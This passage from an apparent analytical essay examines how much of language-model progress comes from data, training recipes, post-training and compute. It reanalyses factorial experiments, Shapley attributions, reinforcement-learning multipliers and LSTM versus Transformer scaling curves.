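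Published models cannot settle how much of a gain comes from the recipe and how much from the training text, because developers usually change both together. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* offers Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, as an example of better algorithms. Gopher matches two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. A reply points out that Gopher's training text included about 20 times as much text from books, as well as a large collection of news. Better-tuned settings at DeepMind could also explain the gap. According to the reply, the example slightly favours data, since Gopher is the older model. That seems right, but a single comparison in which both recipe and data differ is weak evidence for either explanation.

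### Why loss cannot compare two corpora

Suppose a researcher trains the same network on two corpora and measures each model's loss on unseen text from its own corpus. If one corpus consists mostly of repetitive advertisements, its model will have a low loss because advertisements are easy to predict, even if the other model is better.

Testing both models on the same text puts their losses on one scale, but it favours the model whose training text is more like the test. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured before post-training on a fixed sample of its own code. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. Better algorithms or more compute could have caused this, but so could adding more similar code to the training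 data, which might do little for the models' other abilities.

Loss is a more reliable basis for comparing architectures than for comparing datasets. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the training data determine how a model's loss on one text relates to its loss on other texts and tasks. Model size, optimizer settings and even the choice between a Transformer and a very different design have little effect. If two architectures trained on the same corpus reach the same loss, they will therefore tend to do about equally well on other texts and tasks. This may not hold for models trained on different corpora, so comparing corpora requires testing what the models can do.

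### Training every recipe on every corpus

A factorial design tests every combination of options for two inputs, so seven model recipes and seven corpora require 49 training runs at each compute budget. Each corpus is paired with the same seven recipes, so it cannot look good merely because a strong laboratory used it. The results form the kind of table Lewontin wanted instead of a single share for each cause.

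The simplest description of such a table is an additive one:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + r_i + d_j + e_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of recipe $i$ trained on corpus $j$, $\mu$ is the average score, and $r_i$ and $d_j$ are how much the recipe and the corpus raise or lower it. The remainder, $e_{ij}$, contains random error and any interaction between recipe and corpus. Researchers can separate the interaction from the error only by training the same combination more than once with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of its data.

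*DataDecide* (2025) crosses 25 corpora with a range of model sizes to test how well results from small models predict the best corpus for a larger one. Because it uses a single recipe, it cannot show whether the best corpus depends on the recipe. Millidge had proposed training models with an older and a newer recipe on both older and newer data, and expected most of the gain to come from the data.

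*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports an experiment of this type, using an openly published recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes begin with GPT-2 and end with OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over that period, the recipes changed in optimizer, position encoding, normalization, activation function and initialization. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered with a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

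The training budgets ranged from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. At $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, Patel and Han ran every cell of the seven-by-seven grid with one seed each. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Using test scores avoids the problem with loss but adds noise, which they tried to reduce in other parts of the experiment by running several seeds.

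At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of improvements gave a compute multiplier of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes. Patel and Han also give a combined rate of 1.57 times a year.

| Source of the gain, 2019–2025 | Multiplier over six years | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both, by multiplication | 44 | 1.88 |
| Both, from the joint yearly rate | 15 | 1.57 |

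The headline result is that data produced 3.24 times as much of the efficiency gains as recipes did. This figure is the ratio of the two multipliers, $12.0/3.7$, and it exaggerates the difference. The multipliers' natural logarithms are 2.48 and 1.31, so on a log scale data contributed 1.9 times as much as recipes, a split of about 66% to 34%. If both inputs kept improving at the same rates for another six years, the ratio of multipliers would rise to 10.5, but the logarithmic split would not change.

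### Are the two gains independent?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent, because additive effects explain 88% of the variance in the OLMES scores. But if they were fully independent, their multipliers would combine to give a 44-fold gain, about three times the 15-fold gain implied by the joint yearly rate.

The 88% is much weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. In the running example, interactions account for 55 of the 90 points, yet an additive formula fitted to the eight systems also explains 88% of the variance. Additive effects usually explain most of the variance when some options are better than others in nearly every combination, even if the size of their advantage changes a lot. In the case of the threefold gap, the four combinations of old and new recipe with old and new data have multipliers of 1, 3.7, 12.0 and 15. If the score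 rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, additive effects explain 94% of the variance among the four, even though the interaction removes two-thirds of the expected gain.

Some of the unexplained 12% in the real grid will be noise rather than interaction, but one seed per cell is too few to tell how much. The additive formula can also fit some of the noise, since it has 13 independent constants to fit 49 scores. The usual correction for this lowers the share it explains from 88% to about 84%.

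If recipes and datasets do interact, the interpretation depends on which version of one Patel and Han held fixed when they measured the gain from the other. They do not say whether the 12.0 for data applies to the 2019 recipe, the 2025 recipe or an average. They also do not say which dataset, or average across datasets, the 3.7 for the recipe applies to. The next table shows two possibilities that fit a joint gain of 15.

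| Change | If 12.0 and 3.7 used 2019 partners | If 12.0 and 3.7 used 2025 partners |
|---|---|---|
| New data with the old recipe | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| New data with the new recipe | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| New recipe with the old data | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| New recipe with the new data | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Both | 15 | 15 |

If each improvement was measured with the other component from 2019, the two improvements overlap. A new recipe then gives a 3.7-fold gain on old text but only a 1.2-fold gain on new text, perhaps because cleaner data already fix some of the problems the recipe would have fixed. If the other component was from 2025, the improvements reinforce each other, and the gain from new data is three times as large with a new recipe as with an old one. The three published numbers therefore fit opposite accounts of how data and algorithms interact.

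The Shapley value is the same in both columns. For two inputs, it averages the logarithms of the first-in and last-in multipliers, which gives 72% to data and 28% to recipes. These shares are only illustrative, because they assume that both multipliers were measured with partners from the same end of the period. If one was measured with an old partner and the other with a new one, they would be two steps on a single path from the 2019 system to the 2025 one. Their product should then equal the joint gain, unless the multipliers change with compute, so overlap could not explain why it doesn't.

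The gap may also come from uneven progress rather than interactions, because a yearly rate compounds to the right total only if progress is steady. Suppose the 1.57 comes from a straight line fitted, on a logarithmic scale, to the seven systems that pair each year's recipe with the same year's corpus. If the true gain were 44 times, all in the first year, the line would rise by only 1.5 times a year, or about 11 times over the six years. A jump in the last year would have the same effect, while one in the middle would make the total look too large.

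Noise in the scores could also produce a gap of this size. Suppose ten times the compute adds 5 points on OLMES, and chance typically moves a single run's score by 1 point. A threefold gap in compute would then equal about 2.4 points. Measuring the interaction requires four runs, whose random errors combine to about 2 points, so the gap would be barely larger than its uncertainty.

Extrapolation is another possible cause. To match the 2025 system at $10^{19}$ FLOP, the 2019 system would need between $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ and $4.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, far beyond the largest run in the experiment. An analyst can avoid extrapolating by estimating how much compute the 2025 system needs to match the 2019 system at $10^{19}$ FLOP, which is between $2.3 \times 10^{17}$ and $6.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. The two methods agree only if the curves of score against log compute stay the same horizontal distance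 apart.

Under every reading above, the grid supports the claim that data contributed more than recipes at this scale. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the two contributions are independent. Retraining the four corner systems with perhaps ten seeds each would test independence more directly than the other 45 cells do.

The choice of test could also exaggerate the effect of data. Developers of recent corpora often judge a filter by its effect on standard test scores, and OLMES consists of standard tests. Part of the 12.0 may therefore come from text that resembles the test questions and would help less with other tasks.

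### What larger models need from a recipe

Patel and Han argue that work on models mattered mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable at all. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips can run out of memory, and long texts can become too slow to process. A recipe that prevents these failures might look useless in a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP, where they don't occur.

Millidge, whose earlier argument gave data most of the credit, makes the same point in *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026). One example is QK norm, which limits the size of certain numbers inside the attention mechanism. It barely affects the loss of small models, but training large ones can fail without it. Another is the mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only a small part of the network. According to the essay, the largest conventional models have hundreds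 of billions of parameters, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion. A compute multiplier can't express the value of such a change if the old recipe fails before it reaches the new one's performance, just as a speed-up can't be calculated for a problem that an old solver never finishes.

Millidge adds that such bottlenecks usually begin as small inefficiencies and grow with scale. A small experiment should therefore catch some of the benefit of removing them, though perhaps very little. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that differences between architectures can nearly disappear in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, once researchers have tuned every model carefully. By the $6ND$ rule, such a run takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, almost 80 times the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment. To get clearer results, the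 study trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters, used identical batches of data for every architecture and compared the models before any post-training. The study compares only architectures, whereas Patel and Han's figure of 3.7 also includes better optimizers and settings, which may help even the smallest models.

### Does better data still help at scale?

The multiplier for data may also change with scale, and Patel and Han expect it to shrink. Junk text displaces useful material in a small model, which has little capacity, but a large model can absorb the junk and still learn from the rest. Developers of frontier models also use up to 100 times as much text per parameter as would make the best use of training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Strict filtering may leave them with so little text that they would have to repeat it dozens of times.

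Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this directly in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of several sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, repeating the text as often as was useful. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six with little compute but the best with the most compute, and in models with at least 330 million parameters it eventually beat every filter. Large models even benefited from additional web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

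In this experiment, a filter's compute multiplier falls as compute grows and eventually drops below 1. For real corpora, this may happen only at much larger budgets. Mohri and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, and they estimate that a full pool of 240 trillion tokens could overtake a moderately filtered version at around $10^{30}$ FLOP. That is a hundred billion times the largest budget in Patel and Han's grid. A looser filter could become the best choice well below that budget.

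Evidence from larger models suggests that filtering still helps when training compute is far above $10^{19}$ FLOP. The 240-trillion-token pool comes from DataComp-LM, a public benchmark that began in 2024. It gives every team the same training code, so that teams compete only on their choice of data. Its organizers used their own filtered corpus to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much compute. That difference in compute can't be attributed to data alone, because the two models also had different recipes and slightly different scores.

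A later paper, *FLUX* (2026), tries to isolate the effect of data by comparing a new filtering method with DataComp-LM's on models with 3 billion parameters. To reach an average score of 50.48%, a model needed $1.227 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP with DataComp-LM's data and $8.044 \times 10^{20}$ with the new data, a multiplier of about 1.5. The new method's developers ran the comparison themselves, but the result suggests that better data still gave gains at 80 times the scale of Patel and Han's largest runs.

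Small experiments may also understate the value of data because they use so little of it. If a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of compute, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP uses roughly 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText has 9 billion, so even the oldest corpus would be large enough. The 12.0 would then come almost entirely from the quality of the text and would not reflect the far larger size of newer corpora. A model trained on trillions of tokens would have to repeat OpenWebText hundreds of times, and no recipe from 2025 would make up for that.

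## Separating post-training from the base model

Patel and Han's grid stops at the end of pre-training, so it cannot measure what post-training contributes. Epoch AI acknowledges that estimates of yearly software progress do not fully capture post-training either. Post-training gains are also hard to compare because they are usually reported as points on a particular test, and ten points on one test may represent a much larger improvement than ten on another. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put these gains in a common unit by estimating how much extra pre-training compute would have produced the same improvement.

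### Converting a post-training gain into compute

The method has four steps.

1. Take a model trained with compute $C$ and measure its score without the post-training technique.
2. Apply the technique and measure the score again.
3. Estimate $C'$, the training compute with which a model without the technique would reach the second score.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$ to get the compute multiplier.

The simplest way to do the third step is to find a larger untreated model that the treated one beats. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outscores GPT-3 on mathematics tests. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so Toolformer's multiplier on those tests is above 20, though the comparison does not show by how much.

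The alternative is to assume a curve relating score to compute. In one experiment, a model that checks solutions to mathematics problems was trained to judge each step instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by about 8 points. With final-answer checking, a model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

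Davidson and colleagues surveyed fourteen techniques, including better prompts and programs that organise several copies of a model. Most of the techniques they could measure had multipliers above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. But they ran no experiments, and the published results they used may be skewed towards tests on which the techniques did well. Many of the gains were also narrow. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, has a multiplier above 3,900 when measured by how often human judges prefer its answers to those of a fine-tuned baseline, but it shows no gain on many standard language tests.

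A huge multiplier can simply mean that extra compute does little to raise scores on the test. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model, fine-tuned on scientific text, that submits the most common of many sampled answers. A straight-line fit gives it a multiplier of 1.2 million on a set of hard mathematics problems. PaLM improved so slowly with size on those problems that the line must be extended very far to reach Minerva's score. Davidson and colleagues consider some of the values from these fits implausibly high.

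Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) applied the method to the first reasoning models. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it would need about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. Estimates for other tests, and for Anthropic's Claude models, vary widely around a central value of about 10 times.

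GPT-4o was already a post-trained chat model, so the factor of 10 covers only the training in reasoning and what that training enables. The estimate may be too low because OpenAI's larger models also tended to have better algorithms, which makes the curve of score against compute too steep and understates the compute needed to match o1.

### Reinforcement learning as compute, algorithm or data

Training a model to reason takes compute, so part of the multiplier comes from extra compute and the rest from a better method. Dividing the multiplier by the growth in total training compute leaves the part due to the method. Ho and Berg think that the early reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. At 20%, a multiplier of 10 leaves 8.3 for the method, and the extra compute accounts for only 8% of the gain on a log scale. If reinforcement learning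 used as much compute as pre-training, total compute would double and the extra compute would account for 30% of the gain. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* cites a chart suggesting that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had reached that point.

The choice of category matters more when both models are reasoning models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1. In Ord's illustration, this raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, an increase of 9%. An analyst who looks only at the total would credit almost all of o3's improvement to algorithms, while one who counts reinforcement-learning compute separately could credit most of it to the tenfold increase in that compute. The size of the increase in total compute is also in doubt. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?*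 (2025) guesses that reinforcement learning for o3 took about as much chip time as pre-training GPT-4.

Total training compute can fall from one model to the next, as it probably did from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. If we count only total compute, algorithms and data account for more than 100% of the gain, although part of it came from scaling up reinforcement learning.

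Some of the credit may belong to data. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are practice tasks with a way to grade the model's answers, and a tenfold increase in training probably requires many more of them. Redwood Research suggests classifying environments by how developers produce them. Those built by hand resemble purchased data, because a developer can keep buying more. Generating them with a model takes mostly compute. A clever program for generating them is closer to an algorithm.

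A better method of reinforcement learning also improves scores more with the same compute. From OpenAI's charts, Ord estimates that raising a score from 20% to 80% on a mathematics contest takes about 100 times the compute per answer, or 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the slopes in these charts rest on few data points, and cites an experiment in which one method improved more than twice as fast as another for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases needed, so the 10,000 would become 100. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, but it shows that a curve for one training method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general.

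### Compute spent on each answer

A treated model may also use more compute each time it runs. In one case that Davidson and colleagues describe, a model with 6 billion parameters writes 100 solutions to a problem and a second model chooses the best. This beats a single answer from a model with 175 billion parameters, which gives a multiplier above 26. But the technique uses about 200 times as much compute as a single answer from the small model. Since compute per token is roughly proportional to model size, that is about seven times as much as the large model uses for its one answer. A comparison at equal compute would allow the large model several attempts too.

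Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with extended thinking on or off. They assumed the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Under that assumption, the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking measures the effect of training, and the further gain from turning it on measures the effect of longer thinking. Each contributed about half of the total gain on a log scale, so a multiplier of 10 would split into two factors of about 3.2. However, even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

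A fairer comparison holds the number of tokens constant. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* draws a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different thinking budgets and estimates from it the model's score at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer length. The results, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Test | Gain at the old answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
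|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares depend on the order in which Ord adds the two changes, training first and then longer answers. His comparison doesn't include the old model with the longer budget. Ord argues that reinforcement learning is what allows a model to use such long answers productively. If the old model gained nothing from them, training would contribute 6 points on MATH when added first and all 34 when added second. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, would be 20 points, or 59% of the gain, instead of Ord's 18%.

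With two inputs, whichever adds more by itself gets the larger Shapley value. Longer answers would therefore get the larger value on MATH only if they raised the old model's score by more than 6 points without any new training. They might do so if, for example, the old model answered many times and submitted its most common answer. Testing this would require no training. Ord's figures are still the right ones for a company that wants to know what training adds at a fixed running cost.

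The number of tokens needed to reach a given score also changes. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, according to Epoch AI. A gain that required longer answers in one generation of models can therefore look like a gain from training in the next, because the newer model needs fewer tokens to achieve it.

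### Abilities the base model lacks

Post-training multipliers are also undefined when no amount of pre-training would match the post-trained model's score. A language model that can only write text cannot run a program or browse the web, so Davidson and colleagues give no multiplier for most of the software that turns models into agents. They suggest comparing agent designs with each other instead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and includes reinforcement learning among the changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. That claim is too strong for a test like GPQA Diamond, where models without reinforcement learning also improve with scale. It is more convincing for long software tasks. Epoch AI thinks earlier models could not complete some of these with any amount of compute per answer.

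Even a finite multiplier may correspond to a model that nobody could build, because, as Ho and Berg note, there is not enough text for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

Giving the base model many attempts at a problem can show whether it already had an ability before post-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The models solved more puzzles at the first attempt, but for all except the smallest, the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts barely changed. The multiplier for post-training would therefore be large if the test allowed one attempt and close to 1 if it allowed 16. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning also raised the probability of some correct moves that had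 started below 5%. It raised the probability of wrong moves as well, which helps explain why the result over 16 attempts barely changed.

Other experiments show a lasting difference. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), Zeng, Huang and colleagues report that after reinforcement learning, a 24-billion-parameter model kept a lead of at least 13 points over its base even when each had up to 128 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pre-training checkpoint, it raised success on school mathematics with both 1 and 32 attempts. When it followed supervised fine-tuning, it mostly raised the likelihood of answers the model could already produce. The multiplier for reinforcement learning can therefore depend on which post-training steps came before it.

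Part of the gain from post-training can come from finishing more answers, since base models often hit the length limit before they state one. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates this gain from those due to greater reliability and to solving new kinds of problem, and finds that the last is rare. In one case, greater reliability accounted for only a third to a half of the gain, depending on how the gain was split. Raising the base model's length limit would presumably shrink the rest.

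The same study examined 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of eight attempts. It looked for the step that let the trained model succeed where the base model failed, and found that the base model could already produce that step, but less reliably. The choice of problems partly guarantees this result, because a model that has solved a problem once can produce the necessary steps. Problems that the base model never solves would be a harder test of whether it already has those steps.

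### The same post-training on different bases

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces, so its effect depends on the model it starts from. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, training that rewards only final answers needs exponentially many graded answers to improve much on the base model. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) finds a milder dependence in practice, where separate reinforcement-learning runs on the same base model tend to improve on the same problems.

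*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied one reinforcement-learning recipe to two base models with about 3 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved substantially on mathematics. Meta's Llama 3.2 barely improved, and it began answering immediately and then repeating itself until it reached the length limit. When the researchers first trained Llama on about 220 billion more tokens, mostly mathematical text, it performed about as well as Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning. Two versions with 70 and 100 billion tokens of extra training scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one with more training scored higher afterward. A base model's test score can therefore miss part of what the model contributes to the final system.

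Zeng and colleagues used the same training settings on ten base models, so shares can be calculated from real scores. The next table treats Mistral 7B (2023) as the old base and Qwen2.5 7B (2024) as the new one. AMC 2023 is a mathematics contest, and GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

| Test | Old base | Old base, trained | New base | New base, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
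| GSM8K | 21.2 | 75.0 | 88.2 | 91.7 |
| Average of six tests | 5.3 | 18.6 | 40.3 | 55.2 |

The new base model raises the contest score by 30 percentage points without reinforcement learning and by 52.5 with it. The full results are below, in percentage points and Shapley shares.

| Test | Input | First-in | Last-in | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | New base | 30.0 | 52.5 | 66% |
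| AMC 2023 | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | 32.5 | 34% |
| GSM8K | New base | 67.0 | 16.7 | 59% |
| GSM8K | Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Average of six tests | New base | 35.0 | 36.6 | 72% |
| Average of six tests | Reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 14.9 | 28% |

The base model and the training each increase the gain from the other on the contest and reduce it on the word problems. These opposite interactions nearly cancel in the average over six tests, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that the two inputs were independent. The difference is also hard to see in the Shapley shares. Reinforcement learning's share is 34% on the contest and 41% on the word problems, although its last-in contribution falls from 32.5 points to 3.5.

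Reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 less than Mistral, the older base, partly because Qwen2.5 was already close to the maximum score on the word problems. But the gain was also much smaller when measured in odds. Training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 11 for Mistral and 1.5 for Qwen2.5. Zeng and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5 models could already follow instructions and check their own work before this training, which they link to synthetic text in pre-training. Some of what Mistral learned from reinforcement learning was probably already in Qwen2.5.

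This comparison cannot show which property of the new base model mattered, because the two models come from different developers and differ in data, design and compute. The researchers also used simpler prompts for Mistral. The contest has only 40 questions, so the 22.5-point interaction on it equals nine answers.

Shen and colleagues had more control, because they pre-trained every model themselves. They combined different amounts of pre-training and reinforcement learning in 36 ways and fitted the formula

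$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $R$ is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, $L$ is the pre-training loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pre-training tokens. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement-learning compute and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. If $g$ were constant, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would add the same amount to every base, and there would be no interaction. In the experiments $g$ grew with the amount of pre-training text, so each stage made the other more valuable. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The relationship weakened on easy puzzles that strong models had nearly mastered, much as reinforcement learning added little to Qwen2.5 on the word problems.

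Developers can also move post-training data into pre-training. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One model saw only ordinary text, while for the others 20% of the data was worked questions and answers of the kind normally used for fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on such material. The model pre-trained only on ordinary text still performed worse than the weakest of the others, even when its fine-tuning data was doubled.

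The paper concludes that the advantage widens at every stage of post-training, but its averages cover different tests before and after reinforcement learning. If we recalculate them for the eight tests common to both stages, the gap narrows slightly, from about 21 points to 19. After fine-tuning on the same data, the model with the broadest early exposure scored about 56.9 and the one without it scored 36.1. After reinforcement learning, they scored 56.7 and 37.9. Nearly all of the gap therefore existed before reinforcement learning began. An analyst who defines the base model as whatever comes out of pre-training would credit that gap to the base model, although it came from post-training data that the developers had moved to an earlier stage.

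## How the reference model and compute scale change the answer

The gain from reinforcement learning depends on the base model it is applied to. Similarly, the gain from a new architecture can depend on how much compute is used to train the model, which a single compute multiplier can't capture. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore uses a multiplier function, which gives a multiplier for each amount of compute.

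### The multiplier function

If an old algorithm reaches a certain loss with compute $C$, and a new algorithm reaches the same loss with compute $C/f(C)$, then $f$ is the multiplier function. For example, if $f(10^{20}) = 5$, the new algorithm needs only $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to match the old one's loss at $10^{20}$ FLOP.

When both algorithms follow the simple scaling law from the first section, with reducible losses of $A_{\text{old}}\,C^{-\alpha_{\text{old}}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}\,C^{-\alpha_{\text{new}}}$, setting the two losses equal gives

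$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, each law is a straight line, and its exponent sets the slope. If the exponents are equal, the lines are parallel, the power of $C$ is zero, and the multiplier is the same at every scale. Most published multipliers are calculated on that assumption. If the exponents are 0.08 for the old algorithm and 0.10 for the new one, $f$ grows as $C^{0.2}$, so every 100,000-fold increase in compute makes the multiplier ten times larger.

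A multiplier can also shrink with scale. The advantage of the best new optimizers over a well-tuned AdamW fell as Wen and colleagues moved to larger models, and the data filters that Mohri and colleagues tested eventually became harmful. The multiplier can also depend on the ratio of training tokens to parameters, not just on total compute. In the optimizer study, Muon performed best at about 20 tokens per parameter, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it at eight times that ratio.

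### Scaling the LSTM and the Transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained its designs at many sizes to look for differences in slope. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter from C4, a public collection of web text. The paper subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute from $10^{16}$ FLOP upwards.

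| Design | Exponent $\alpha$ | Coefficient $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| "Retro" Transformer, with four older components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The LSTM's loss clearly falls more slowly than the modern Transformer's as compute increases. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

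The two Transformers' slopes differ by only 0.004, and the paper treats the changes between the two models as independent of scale. But even this small difference adds up over a long extrapolation. On the fitted curves, the modern version's advantage over the Retro version grows from about 1.2 times at $10^{17}$ FLOP to about 2 times at $10^{22}$ FLOP.

There is some independent evidence from speech recognition that the slopes differ. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) trained both designs to predict the next moments of recorded speech and found exponents of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, though the LSTM was better at small sizes. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by only about 1.4 in speech, compared with 1.9 for the modern Transformer in text. Other studies cited in *On the Origin*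 found little difference in exponents between architectures.

### Two multipliers from one pair of curves

The paper puts the compute of a notable model in 2023 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The Retro Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at that scale depends on which of the two models is given that much compute.

| Model with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | Its reducible loss | Compute the other model needs to match it | Multiplier |
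|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.31 | $5.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP | about 235 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.81 | $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | about 1,400 |

The first row shows how much compute an LSTM developer would save by switching to the Transformer at the same performance. The second shows how much more compute a Transformer developer would need to reach today's performance with an LSTM. The two numbers would be equal if the curves were parallel.

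The formal definition in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies the compute budget to the old algorithm, which implies a factor of 235. But the paper's published figure for this step is 1,309, which matches the 1,400 in the second row, as rounding in the exponents can easily account for the difference. Readers who interpret the published figure using the formal definition will therefore think the Transformer saves an LSTM developer over five times as much compute as the curves imply.

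### What happens to compute's share

In the first section's example, the split between an optimizer and extra compute did not depend on their order, because the optimizer had a constant multiplier. The order does matter for an improvement like the Transformer. Suppose the old system is an LSTM with $10^{18}$ FLOP and the new one is a Retro Transformer with $10^{22}$ FLOP. The fitted curves give the LSTM compute needed to match the loss of each combination of architecture and compute.

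| System | Equivalent LSTM compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| LSTM with $10^{18}$ FLOP | $10^{18}$ |
| LSTM with $10^{22}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ |
| Transformer with $10^{18}$ FLOP | $6 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Transformer with $10^{22}$ FLOP | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ |

The total rise is 7.1 orders of magnitude. Compute contributes 4.0 of them (56%) if it is counted first, and 5.3 (75%) if the Transformer is counted first. Compute's Shapley value, which is the average over the two orders, is 66% of the total.

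Changing the unit from LSTM compute to Transformer compute reduces the total rise to 5.4 orders of magnitude but leaves all these percentages unchanged, because both units are rescaled versions of the logarithm of the loss. The choice of reference can therefore change a multiplier greatly without changing the percentages, provided the analyst uses one reference throughout and says which input came first.

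### How far the curves have to stretch

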